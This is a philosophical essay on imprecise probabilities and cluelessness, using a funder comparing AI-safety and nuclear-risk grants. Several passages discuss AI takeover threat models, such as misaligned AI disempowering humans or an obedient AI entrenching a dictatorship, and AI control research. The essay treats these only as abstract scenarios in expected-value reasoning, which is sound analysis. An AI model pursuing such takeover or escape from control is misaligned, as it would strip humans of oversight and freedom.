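In the earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson discusses someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, who doesn't want to judge either career at least as good as the other. This person may have no ranking of the two, or their ranking may be indeterminate, as it can be indeterminate whether someone is tall. The small-improvement test can't distinguish these interpretations, because a slightly better law career need not be determinately better than the clarinet career. Credal sets can also be interpreted either way. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013), Roberts treats imprecise credences as a case of vagueness and argues that this avoids Elga's objection about the two bets.

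The set's limits are vague, as already noted, and this is the vagueness that matters most to a funder. Here the grants are clearly unranked only if every defensible version of the set includes values of *w* both above and below 0.121.

An unfinished analysis is easier to fix. Gustafsson doesn't think people have a gap in their preferences just because they haven't compared two options yet. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank the options a certain way when comparing them, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the answer. A funder may have a range of probabilities for each risk but not have worked out which AI probability goes with which nuclear probability, or what share of the risk each grant removes. That funder hasn't finished comparing the grants. The grants are incomparable on the present evidence only if the set of probabilities still gives conflicting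 rankings after the funder has done those calculations.

### Incomparable because of beliefs or values

Much of the philosophical literature on incomparability is about difficulties in comparing value that remain even when someone knows all the facts, not about imprecise probabilities. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine Patricia, who is choosing whether to become an artist or a banker. Even if she knew exactly how each life would go, it might be that neither was better for her, and an extra $1,000 in salary might not change that. Raz would call the two lives incommensurable. Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks it is vague which is better.

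The funder could rank the two options if they knew how fast AI will progress. AI work would be better if progress will be fast, and nuclear work would be better if it will be slow. Every function in the set also measures value the same way, as the probability of preventing a loss of fixed size. The incomparability in this example therefore comes entirely from beliefs.

A real funder might face both kinds of incomparability. Suppose AI systems take control permanently but leave people comfortable, while a nuclear war leaves a small population that is free but never recovers. Some people could not rank those outcomes even if they knew every detail. For them, learning how fast AI will progress might not be enough to rank the grants. The example avoids this by assuming that every catastrophe is equally bad.

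### The money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses one to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. In a simple version, a funder is about to make the AI grant when an intermediary offers to swap it for the nuclear grant, and then to swap that for an AI grant that is 1% less effective. Neither swap goes against the funder's preferences, but together they leave the funder with a worse AI grant. A funder who knows about both offers can refuse the first swap, because accepting it might lead to something worse than the original grant and can't lead to anything they prefer to it.

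Gustafsson then designs a pump that exploits this precaution. The funder knows the whole sequence in advance.

| Stage | Accept and get | Refuse and get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI grant, 1% worse | Stage 2 |
| 2 | AI grant, 2% worse | Stage 3 |
| 3 | Nuclear grant | Stage 4 |
| 4 | Nuclear grant, 1% worse | Original AI grant |

The funder reasons backwards from the last stage. At stage 4 they have no preference, so they might accept or refuse. Refusing at stage 3 could therefore leave them with the worse nuclear grant, and could not get them anything they prefer to the nuclear grant on offer, so they would accept. Stage 2 is then a choice between the AI grant that is 2% worse and the nuclear grant, and they might choose either. Refusing at stage 1 could therefore leave them with the AI grant that is 2% worse, and could not get them anything they prefer to the one that is 1% worse, so they accept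 the first offer. They end up with a grant 1% worse than the original, which they could have kept by refusing every offer.

This argument applies to imprecise beliefs as much as to incomplete values, because it depends only on the pattern of preferences, not on what produces it. The funder also can't reply that nobody will ever make such offers, because Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in.

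A better reply is to reject the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, not on those already refused. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. Włodek Rabinowicz has suggested that people keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. A funder who planned to keep the AI grant would refuse the first three offers and then take the AI grant at stage 4, since they don't prefer the worse nuclear grant. If they can count on doing that, they have no reason to pay at stage 1. Gustafsson accepts that his pump fails if rationality requires people to keep to plans in this way. He doubts that it does, because the funder's only reason not to plan on the worse nuclear grant was that a better one was available, and by stage 4 it no longer is.

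The online essay *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, including a crucial one that it considers likely to be false. Separability looks like the weakest assumption here. Suppose the funder never takes anything strictly worse than an option they have already refused. Having refused the better nuclear grant at stage 3, they could not take the worse one at stage 4, so they would end up with the original AI grant. Gustafsson regards past options as sunk costs that should not affect the choice. But the funder has no preference between the options at stage 4, so choosing on the basis of what they refused earlier is no worse by their own standards, and it protects them from a certain loss. This rule makes the funder behave as if they had a ranking, but only within the sequence, since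 they could equally well have stopped at the nuclear grant at stage 3.

Even if Gustafsson is right, the pump, like Elga's bets, doesn't show which grant should come first.

### The two envelopes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a problem that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. In a version with grants, a fair coin determines what each of two envelopes contains, and the funder must choose one before seeing how the coin lands.

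| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain envelope | AI grant | Nuclear grant |
| Bonus envelope | Nuclear grant + bonus | AI grant + bonus |

The coin has nothing to do with AI progress. The plain envelope is worth (0.60 + 0.02)/2 = 0.31 under *p*₁ and (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06 under *p*₂. The bonus adds 0.002 under every function, so the bonus envelope is worth 0.312 under *p*₁ and 0.062 under *p*₂, and under maximality the funder should prefer it.

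The funder prefers the bonus envelope now but knows that this preference will disappear once they see the coin. If it lands heads, the AI grant is worth 0.60 under one probability function and 0.02 under the other, while the nuclear grant with the bonus is worth 0.022 and 0.102 respectively. Neither grant is better under both functions, so the funder has no preference between them. The same is true if the coin lands tails.

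This looks odd because people usually think it is safe to defer to someone who shares their aims and knows more. *The Limits of Kindness*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's later book, defines "Deferentialism" as the view that you may adopt the attitude your better-informed self would have. Under this view, choosing the bonus envelope is optional. Under the competing view, "Prospectism", the funder compares the chances each envelope offers now and so prefers the bonus.

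Francis and Gustafsson show that you should not defer to your future self about every attitude. Suppose one bet pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you will prefer one once you have seen the coin. So knowing that you will lack an attitude later is not always a reason to lack it now. It is much safer to defer to a future preference for a particular option. If the bonus envelope would be better according to every probability function after heads, and also after tails, then it is already better according to every function.

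Reflection principles apply a similar requirement to beliefs. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. Each function in the set satisfies this. Under *p*₁, the bonus envelope's advantage will be −0.578 after heads or +0.582 after tails, which averages +0.002. Under *p*₂, it will be +0.082 or −0.078, which also averages +0.002. But while the advantage is +0.002 under every function before the coin lands, afterward it is positive under some functions and negative under others, whichever way the coin lands.

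Philosophers call this kind of spreading "dilation", and many consider it an objection to imprecise credences. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. Because of dilation, though, a funder who looks at the coin before choosing could pick the plain envelope whichever way it lands, and so give up a bonus that is a gain under every function. The funder can avoid this by choosing before looking, or by making a plan and keeping to it.

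Hare's original problem is harder than the funder's. A person can't rank his prizes even with full information, so a fully informed person would certainly have no preference between the envelopes. A funder who knew both how the coin landed and the pace of AI progress would always prefer one envelope. On heads, for example, they would want the plain envelope if progress is fast and the bonus envelope if it is slow. The funder therefore can't justify ignoring the bonus by deferring to a fully informed self. Only deference to a partly informed self, who has seen the coin but doesn't know the pace of AI progress, conflicts with maximality.

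For people with incomplete values, preferring the bonus envelope also needs an argument. Francis and Gustafsson add a third envelope, which holds the nuclear grant on heads and the AI grant on tails, with no bonus. The bonus envelope is better than the third whichever way the coin lands, so if the third is as good as the plain one, the bonus envelope is better than the plain one too. When the prizes can't be ranked even in principle, someone might object that swapping them between heads and tails makes a difference, so Francis and Gustafsson argue separately that it doesn't. For the funder, arithmetic shows that the swap makes no difference, since both envelopes without the bonus are worth 0.31 under *p*₁ and 0.06 under *p*₂.

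Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends comparing the chances. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that refusing to do so can make preferences intransitive. He considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer an option to a rival that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that includes this principle will sometimes rank X above Y and Y above Z without ranking X above Z. He thinks the resulting money pump is more serious than the one against preference gaps.

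### Lotteries that beat what their prizes cannot

A more recent set of arguments starts from negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives the example of a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. The consumer doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to keeping what they have, and feels the same about gaining four oranges and losing two apples. An even lottery between those trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would certainly like. But they prefer neither trade to keeping what they have, so negative dominance rules out preferring the lottery.

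Under the independence axiom, a preference between two lotteries should hold when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Lederman proves that this axiom conflicts with negative dominance when preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes have gaps, given natural assumptions about those gaps. He develops a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence.

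Tarsney and colleagues argue that incomparability and negative dominance together conflict with concern for individuals. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a coin toss decides which lives two people get. In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin determines which is which. In the second, both get a slightly improved artist's life on heads, and both become bankers on tails. No outcome of the second lottery seems better than any outcome of the first, so by negative dominance the second lottery isn't better. Yet it improves each person's prospects, because each has the same chance of being a banker but would otherwise get the improved artist's life instead of the ordinary one. Anyone who thinks a lottery is better overall when it gives everyone better prospects therefore has to prefer the second.

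They present this as an argument that lives and outcomes are always comparable. They also say that the most natural way to keep incomparability is to reject negative dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson give a good reason to reject it. A job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday seems better than an even gamble between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days, because the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the jobs the gamble might give them. Negative dominance takes into account only the overall rankings of outcomes, and so leaves out the money and holidays that make people care about those rankings.

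The funder's preferences have a similar structure. The earlier lottery, which gives a 25% chance of the AI grant and a 75% chance of the nuclear grant, beats resilience work under every function, although neither grant does so by itself. The funder would violate negative dominance if the grants were final outcomes. But each grant is a gamble whose final outcome is either a catastrophe or no catastrophe, and the funder can rank those two. The lottery might end without a catastrophe and resilience work might end with one, so the funder complies with negative dominance as stated.

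The funder also complies with a weaker principle that Tarsney and colleagues suggest for people who treat incomparability as indeterminacy. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if it has some better outcome under every admissible way of completing the ranking, though the outcome can differ between completions. Here, each function in the set counts as a completion, and the two grants are the prizes. AI work beats resilience work under *p*₁, nuclear work beats it under *p*₂, and at least one of them beats it under every mixture.

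Tarsney and colleagues also argue that if all outcomes are comparable, then so are lotteries over them, at least when the lotteries have finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities. Their proof requires further assumptions, including transitivity and a form of impartiality between people, and it covers lotteries whose probabilities are given. The funder has no single probability of catastrophe for either grant, so ranking every outcome and every such lottery would still not rank AI work against nuclear work.

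## Adding effects on the long-run future

If the weight on fast AI progress is at least 0.2, AI work beats nuclear work by at least 0.052 millionths, and both rules require choosing AI work. That margin includes only the catastrophes that the grants would prevent by 2100. The grants would have other consequences, and a funder who cares about impartial good has to count all of them, however late they occur.

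### Lenman's argument

Johann Kühberger, music director of Passau cathedral, told his successor that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen uses the story to show how an obviously good act can have terrible consequences decades later.

Trivial acts can have effects that last just as long. In an example from Greaves, you stop to help an old woman across the road, so you both get to places at slightly different times. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is partly a consequence of your help, and each generation adds more people who would not otherwise have existed.

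In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, Lenman (2000) objected to consequentialism, the view that consequences determine which actions are right. He argued that if nobody has any idea what an action's long-term effects will be, nobody can tell what consequentialism requires. An online reply with the same title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, answers that the question of what matters comes before whether people can track it. A funder who already cares about impartial good can accept that answer and still not know which grant to make.

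Some philosophers have tried to show that the distant effects are small. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects fade, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. But if an action leads to a different child being born, its effects include that child's whole life. Others suggest that the good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves replies that, as in a random walk, the total tends to end up further from zero as the number of effects grows. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total ends up about 80 units from zero on average. She accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will in fact turn out better than another.

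### Unknowns that cancel and unknowns that don't

A funder only needs to know which grant has the higher expected value, not which will turn out better. Helping the old woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and every story about helping has an equally plausible counterpart about not helping. Greaves concludes that a person should have equal credence in both. The two possibilities then add zero to the difference in expected value, however large the effects would be. She calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

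Her reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and without limits it does contradict itself, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are described, as it did with the equal weights on the range from 2% to 20%. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, even though nobody can yet state them exactly. Analyses of medical trials start from similar assumptions, so anyone who rejected all such assumptions would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle cannot be defended independently but argues that practical reasoning cannot do without it.

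Greaves finds a more serious problem in cases she calls "complex", where a person has specific reasons to think one action will have better long-run effects, specific reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, foreign money for clinics saves lives, but it may make citizens less likely to demand health care from their own governments. As with the arguments about overpopulation, nothing justifies treating the two considerations as equally strong.

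*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Some cases are hard to classify, but when choosing between two grants, we can usually ask whether there is any particular reason to expect a given effect more from one than from the other. Nobody has such a reason about which grant will lead to the birth of a dictator, whereas several people have offered reasons why AI safety research might speed up AI.

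### Malaria nets and wishes

The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated nets at about $4.50 each. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on the average wish for a critically ill child, which would pay for about 1,670 nets. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. On these effects alone, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is far better than giving to Make-A-Wish.

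Mogensen describes effects that the comparison leaves out. If more children survive, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents who expect their children to live have smaller families. Studies disagree about how far the fall in births offsets the fall in deaths. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world, but it also produces more inventions, and adding people with good lives may be valuable in itself. Less malaria could also affect economic growth, the environment and the pace of technology, which could in turn affect the risk of human extinction.

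Even a tiny effect on the probability of extinction would matter more than all the other effects. Mogensen cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as reducing the probability of extinction by one in ten quadrillion. No study could detect a change that small or show whether it was an increase or a decrease.

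Mogensen thinks a rational person's credal set will therefore include at least one function under which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. Because the nets have the higher expected value under other functions, maximality permits a donor to choose either charity. He admits he can't prove the set must be this wide. Philosophers have no worked-out theory of how evidence determines a credal set, and people can't always tell what their evidence is. His case "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition", though he thinks the intuition is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. Anyone who finds the nets better even under the most pessimistic defensible function can reject his conclusion without rejecting maximality.

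The choice of rule also matters when more charities are available. If nets did harm by enlarging the population, a programme that slowed population growth would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. Suppose that under every function in the set, some charity is better than Make-A-Wish, but no single one is better under all of them. E-admissibility would then forbid giving to Make-A-Wish, while maximality would permit it. Mogensen doubts that such alternatives exist, since family planning programmes may also have harmful side effects.

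Mogensen's doubts also apply to work on reducing extinction risk, because its results unfold too slowly for anyone to observe, and intuitive conjectures have a poor record in fields where people can test them. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while taking the long term seriously and not playing down the uncertainty.

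### Known long-run effects of AI and nuclear work

Both of the funder's causes have long-run side effects that could be good or bad.

| Effect | How it might be good | How it might be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **AI work:** pace of progress | Restrictions give safety research time to catch up | Controllable AI is more useful, which attracts money and speeds up progress |
| **AI work:** concentration of power | Agreements stop any one state or company from gaining a decisive lead | Obedient AI lets whoever controls it hold power indefinitely |
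| **AI work:** the civilisation that survives | People stay free to correct their moral mistakes | People use their control to make today's mistakes permanent |
| **Nuclear work:** deterrence | Fewer weapons on alert mean fewer accidents | States that fear nuclear war less may fight more conventional wars |
| **Nuclear work:** great-power relations | Talks build the trust that an AI treaty would need | Rivals that limit warheads may compete harder in military AI |
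| **Nuclear work:** recovery after a war | Humanity avoids a collapse it might never recover from | Humanity misses a warning that might have made it more careful |

The entries on power are especially awkward for AI safety research. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* how an authoritarian state that developed superintelligent AI first could achieve world domination. An AI police force would prevent rebellions, an AI army would rule out coups, and the leader could eventually hand control to an AI system with the same goals. This would require AI that obeys orders, so research that helps people control AI could make a takeover by machines less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger comes from the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous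 technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. If he is right, a technical solution to the control problem would leave much of the danger. Work on international agreements might reduce it, so two grants that both count as "AI work" can have opposite effects on the distribution of power.

A nuclear war that killed most of humanity might frighten the survivors into handling later technologies, including AI, with great care. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* goes further and argues that nobody can justifiably think that nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones in a billion years. But survivors might also fail to rebuild, or rebuild and forget what they learned. Governments have prepared poorly for another pandemic since COVID-19, which is a reason to doubt that disasters teach lasting lessons. A funder can accept that a war might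 make survivors more careful without giving that possibility as much weight as the danger of permanent collapse.

### What each catastrophe leaves behind

The example has so far assumed that preventing a catastrophe is good, and equally good whichever catastrophe is prevented. Both assumptions are open to question.

The future could be bad on balance, for example if it contained suffering on an enormous scale. Preventing a catastrophe would then do harm. At *w* = 0.2, the value of AI work would change from 0.136 to −0.136, and the value of nuclear work from 0.084 to −0.084. Nuclear work would be the less harmful grant, and keeping the money would be better than either. If a credal set includes both this view and the view that the future is good on balance, the two grants are incomparable.

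Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI work can be worthwhile even then, because an AI takeover need not leave the universe empty. The AI could settle other star systems in pursuit of its goals and create a huge population, possibly of AI systems whose welfare matters morally. A long-lived civilisation would then exist with or without the takeover, and AI work would aim to make it better. The same reasoning appeals to people who doubt that it would be bad if future generations never existed. They have less reason to prevent extinction, but as much reason as anyone to improve lives that will exist anyway.

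In a simple model, every AI catastrophe is a takeover, every nuclear catastrophe is extinction, and extinction has a value of 0. Let *H* be the value of a future that people control and *T* the value of a future after a takeover. At *w* = 0.2, AI work is worth 0.136 × (*H* − *T*) and nuclear work is worth 0.084 × *H*.

| *H* | *T* | AI work | Nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.084 |
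| 1 | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.272 | 0.084 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.272 | −0.084 |

The first row is the original example. In the second, the AI's civilisation is half as good as a human one, so a takeover loses half as much value as extinction, and nuclear work is better. The two grants are equally good when *T* is about 0.38. In the third row, life after a takeover is terrible, which doubles the value of AI work. The last row is the case Greaves and MacAskill have in mind, where the human future is bad and the alternative is worse.

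Their argument is limited because some AI catastrophes would simply kill everyone. AI work therefore also prevents some extinctions, and to that extent it does harm if the human future is bad. A funder would also need some idea of how good or bad a future run by AI would be, and there is very little evidence about that. If the set includes both *T* = 0 and *T* = 0.5, the funder can't rank AI and nuclear risk, even if the human future is certain to be good.

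### How large a difference in side effects removes the ranking

Suppose again that all catastrophes are equally bad and worth preventing. Let *d* be the side effects of AI work minus those of nuclear work, measured in millionths of absolute probability of avoiding catastrophe. AI work's total lead is then 0.66*w* − 0.08 + *d*. Without side effects, the smallest lead is 0.052, at *w* = 0.2.

If *d* could be anything from −0.06 to +0.06 at every *w*, AI work's lead at *w* = 0.2 would range from −0.008 to +0.112. Nuclear work would be better under some functions in the set and AI work under others, so maximality would permit both. The ranking disappears once *d* can fall below −0.052, a difference of about 1 in 19 million.

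| Lowest possible *d* | AI work's lead at *w* = 0.2 | AI work leads even at that *d* when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.052 | *w* is anywhere from 0.2 to 1 |
| −0.04 | +0.012 | *w* is anywhere from 0.2 to 1 |
| −0.06 | −0.008 | *w* is above 0.212 |
| −0.20 | −0.148 | *w* is above 0.424 |
| −0.58 | −0.528 | Never |

To remove the ranking, the difference in side effects has to exceed one in 19 million, which is 38% of the AI grant's intended benefit at *w* = 0.2 (about 1 in 7.4 million). Although that difference sounds too small to rule out, a funder might have good reasons to think that an AI grant's side effects are less than a third as large as its intended effect. The case for malaria nets is much more vulnerable to side effects, because on Bostrom's figures a change of one in ten quadrillion in extinction risk outweighs a life saved, and nobody could rule out a side effect of that size.

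The ranking also depends on which view of AI progress each side effect goes with. Suppose AI work does harm by speeding up AI, but only if progress is fast, so that *d* is −0.20 under *p*₁ and 0 under *p*₂. The lead is then 0.46*w* − 0.08, which is 0.012 at *w* = 0.2 and grows with *w*. The ranking therefore survives this side effect, although one of −0.06 that applies at every *w* removes it. At *w* = 0.2, where AI work's lead is narrowest, the −0.06 side effect reduces the lead by the full 0.06, while the −0.20 side effect reduces it by only 0.04.

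Only the part of a side effect that differs between the grants counts towards *d*. Suppose either grant would draw public attention to existential risk, and that this could raise or lower the probability of avoiding catastrophe by as much as 10 millionths, almost 200 times the margin of 0.052. Under each function, this effect changes the value of both grants by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 0.052 or more. The funder would still know which grant was better, despite being clueless about whether either was better than keeping the money.

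### Whether targeted work escapes the problem

Greaves and MacAskill think cluelessness is much less of a threat to work aimed directly at the long-term future, because such work does not rely on chance effects centuries later. They consider it "overly pessimistic" to insist that funding AI safety is no more likely to make AI safer than to do harm. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

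To critics who favour credal sets, they reply that no reasonable set includes a function pessimistic enough to make malaria nets better than AI work. They are less sure of this than of the corresponding claim about a single precise credence. (Their answer to worries about consequences nobody has thought of belongs with the next section.)

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can mitigate complex cluelessness when they try to do good in the near term, but that turning to long-term work is not a promising way to avoid it. In his view, serious attempts to improve the long-term future are prone to backfire because there are systematic reasons why their results are hard to predict. For example, concern for safety motivated the founders of some of the companies now racing to build more powerful AI systems.

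Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, their argument does not rank AI work against nuclear work. They compare AI work with malaria nets, whose intended benefits are tiny compared with what is at stake in the far future. Nuclear work also aims at the far future, so an AI grant can be well worth making and still be worse than a nuclear grant. If *d* is −0.06 because AI work does harm, the AI grant is worth 0.136 − 0.06 = 0.076 at *w* = 0.2. The benefit of success still outweighs the harm, but the nuclear grant is worth 0.084. To keep the ranking, the funder needs an upper limit on the difference in side effects, and the claim that AI work does more good than harm does not provide one.

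### Whether maximality would permit almost anything

The reasoning that leaves a donor free to choose Make-A-Wish seems to apply far beyond charity. Greaves points out that when a government decides whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. The same is true when a person decides which job to take, whether to have children or even whether to give up caffeine. If the credal set in each case includes some probability functions that favor one side and some that favor the other, maximality permits every option. A comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* makes a similar point about choices that concern only a person's own interests.

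Adding long-run effects makes maximality even more permissive. The 10% better nuclear grant was better than the old one under every probability function, as long as nuclear work did only good. If the set includes a function under which nuclear work does net harm, a grant that does 10% more of everything does 10% more harm under that function. Maximality would then no longer require the funder to choose the more effective organisation.

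Some of these results are less strange than they look. A person deciding whether to cross a busy road has good evidence about the danger, and cares much more about the next few decades of one life than about the distant future. A government considering war has duties to keep its treaties and protect its citizens, which maximality applied to impartial good does not cover. Maximality also still rules out an option if another has the same side effects and greater benefits, as in the example of public attention.

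That defence is weakest for the people who feel cluelessness most, those who want to maximise impartial good. Greaves observes that most people live comfortably with some arbitrariness in everyday decisions, and that someone paralysed by it every time would seem to have a pathology. She suggests that donors who agonise over long-run effects may be making the same mistake, or may be troubled by something other than a conflict between reasons they can't weigh against each other.

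Critics can also argue that one of the premises must be false, because it is hard to believe that a perfectly benevolent person has no more reason to prevent malaria than to grant wishes. This doesn't show which premise is false. The credal sets might be too wide, maximality might give too much influence to a few extreme functions, or it might be a mistake to count consequences over all of time. The objection is also much weaker against the claim that AI work and nuclear work are unranked, because most people are confident that preventing malaria is the better choice, but few are as confident about how AI and nuclear work compare.

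## Allowing for consequences no one has thought of

The side effects considered so far are only those that somebody has already thought of. Someone listing the effects of nuclear weapons in 1950 would have left out nuclear winter, which scientists did not model until the 1980s. In an older example from Greaves and MacAskill, medieval people who wanted to benefit the distant future would not have considered how much good science could do, and might have worked to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

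Greaves and MacAskill treat this as ordinary uncertainty, in which a person who lacks information about consequences can still weigh up the possibilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem is worse and leaves people with no impartial reason to choose any action over any other.

### The three premises

Unawareness, in DiGiovanni's sense, means that some possible consequences have not occurred to anyone, and that people have thought of others only in vague terms. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. A gambler who doesn't know how a die will land can still list the six results and what each one pays, but nobody can make such a list for the whole future.

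DiGiovanni restated the argument as three premises in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026).

According to the normative premise, a person can prefer option A to option B on impartial grounds only if they expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence of both options, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb. They don't have to know that A would have the higher expected value, but their reasons must favour A on balance.

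According to the conceptual premise, someone whose grasp of the consequences is coarse enough has no basis for expecting their idealised self to favour either option. This rules out giving each option a precise expected value, and also rules out accepting that no precise value is justified but still making a best guess about which option is better. A funder with a credal set has already given up precise values, though not necessarily best guesses.

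The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms involved and have often succeeded in similar situations. He thinks neither condition is met for consequences that involve superintelligence, the settlement of space and possibly other universes. People who try to do the most good have instead kept discovering considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

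If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. This applies to doing nothing and to doing more research first. Honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on total consequences can still guide a choice. DiGiovanni is not certain of the empirical premise. In August 2026 he told a reader of the summary that people are "probably" clueless about any two actions at present, and that much more evidence and better theories might change this for some pairs.

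### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

To compare options under these conditions, DiGiovanni defines an "unawareness-inclusive expected value". The calculation has four steps.

1. List the hypotheses about the future that have occurred to you, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Break each hypothesis into more specific versions. "Misaligned AI takes over" might become "it turns everything within reach into paperclips" and "it leaves humans 1% of what it controls".
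3. Give each version a precise value. Then, for each option, collect all the reasonable ways of spreading probability over the versions.
4. Work out the option's expected value under each of these probability functions. The unawareness-inclusive expected value is the whole set of results.

Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip future is worth 0 and the shared one 0.1. One probability function in the set gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the expected value of a takeover is 0.02. Another reverses the probabilities, which raises the expected value to 0.08.

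DiGiovanni then ranks options, in effect, by maximality. He adds a reason to expect very wide sets. He admits that the specific versions and their values are arbitrary too, and calls the model "the least bad formalization" of a vague state of mind.

DiGiovanni argues for wide sets partly because people don't discover possibilities at random. Someone who likes to act may think mostly of reasons why action would help, and everyone's ideas depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might help a hostile AI win human sympathy and take over. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide whether the campaigner should also become more pessimistic about everything they haven't thought of, or by how much.

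Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem, because the number of categories grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, and each would still include futures in which the campaign helps and futures in which it does harm.

### The worked case

DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. He distinguishes four long-run outcomes. For each, he gives a range for how much the research might change its probability and a range for how good it would be.

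| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Rogue:** AI disempowers humans and settles space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| **Benevolent:** fairly benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| **Malevolent:** fairly malevolent humans settle space | Whatever balances the others | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| **Other:** everything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the research is the sum of each outcome's change in probability multiplied by its value. In one favourable case, the probability of Rogue falls by 0.020, while Benevolent rises by 0.010, Other by 0.009 and Malevolent by 0.001. If Rogue is worth 0.7, Benevolent 2.0, Other 0 and Malevolent −0.2, the net effect is −0.014 + 0.020 + 0 − 0.0002, or +0.0058. If Benevolent is worth only 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the net effect is −0.0122.

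He gives three such pairs, each of which changes the sign of the result.

| What varies | Favourable version | Net effect | Unfavourable version | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the probability of Rogue | Falls by 0.005 | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.005 | −0.0045 |
| Where the probability taken from Rogue goes | All to Benevolent | +0.0010 | A fifth to Benevolent, the rest to Other | −0.0003 |

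DiGiovanni uses the first pair to ask whether a benevolent human future is better than a rogue AI's. But the sign changes when the human future is worth about 1.42, twice the AI's 0.7, because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent. Nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing here. The result therefore depends as much on the catch-all as on the comparison between humans and AI. The same is true of the second pair, where Rogue is worth 0. Making Rogue likelier does not itself cause a loss, and the loss comes from taking more probability away from Other.

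He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The case therefore shows what follows from wide ranges but gives no evidence for them. For simplicity, he also allows any value to be combined with any change in probability. A funder who has reason to exclude some combinations may be able to rank the two risks again, as the earlier pairings of AI risk and nuclear risk showed.

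### AI work against nuclear work

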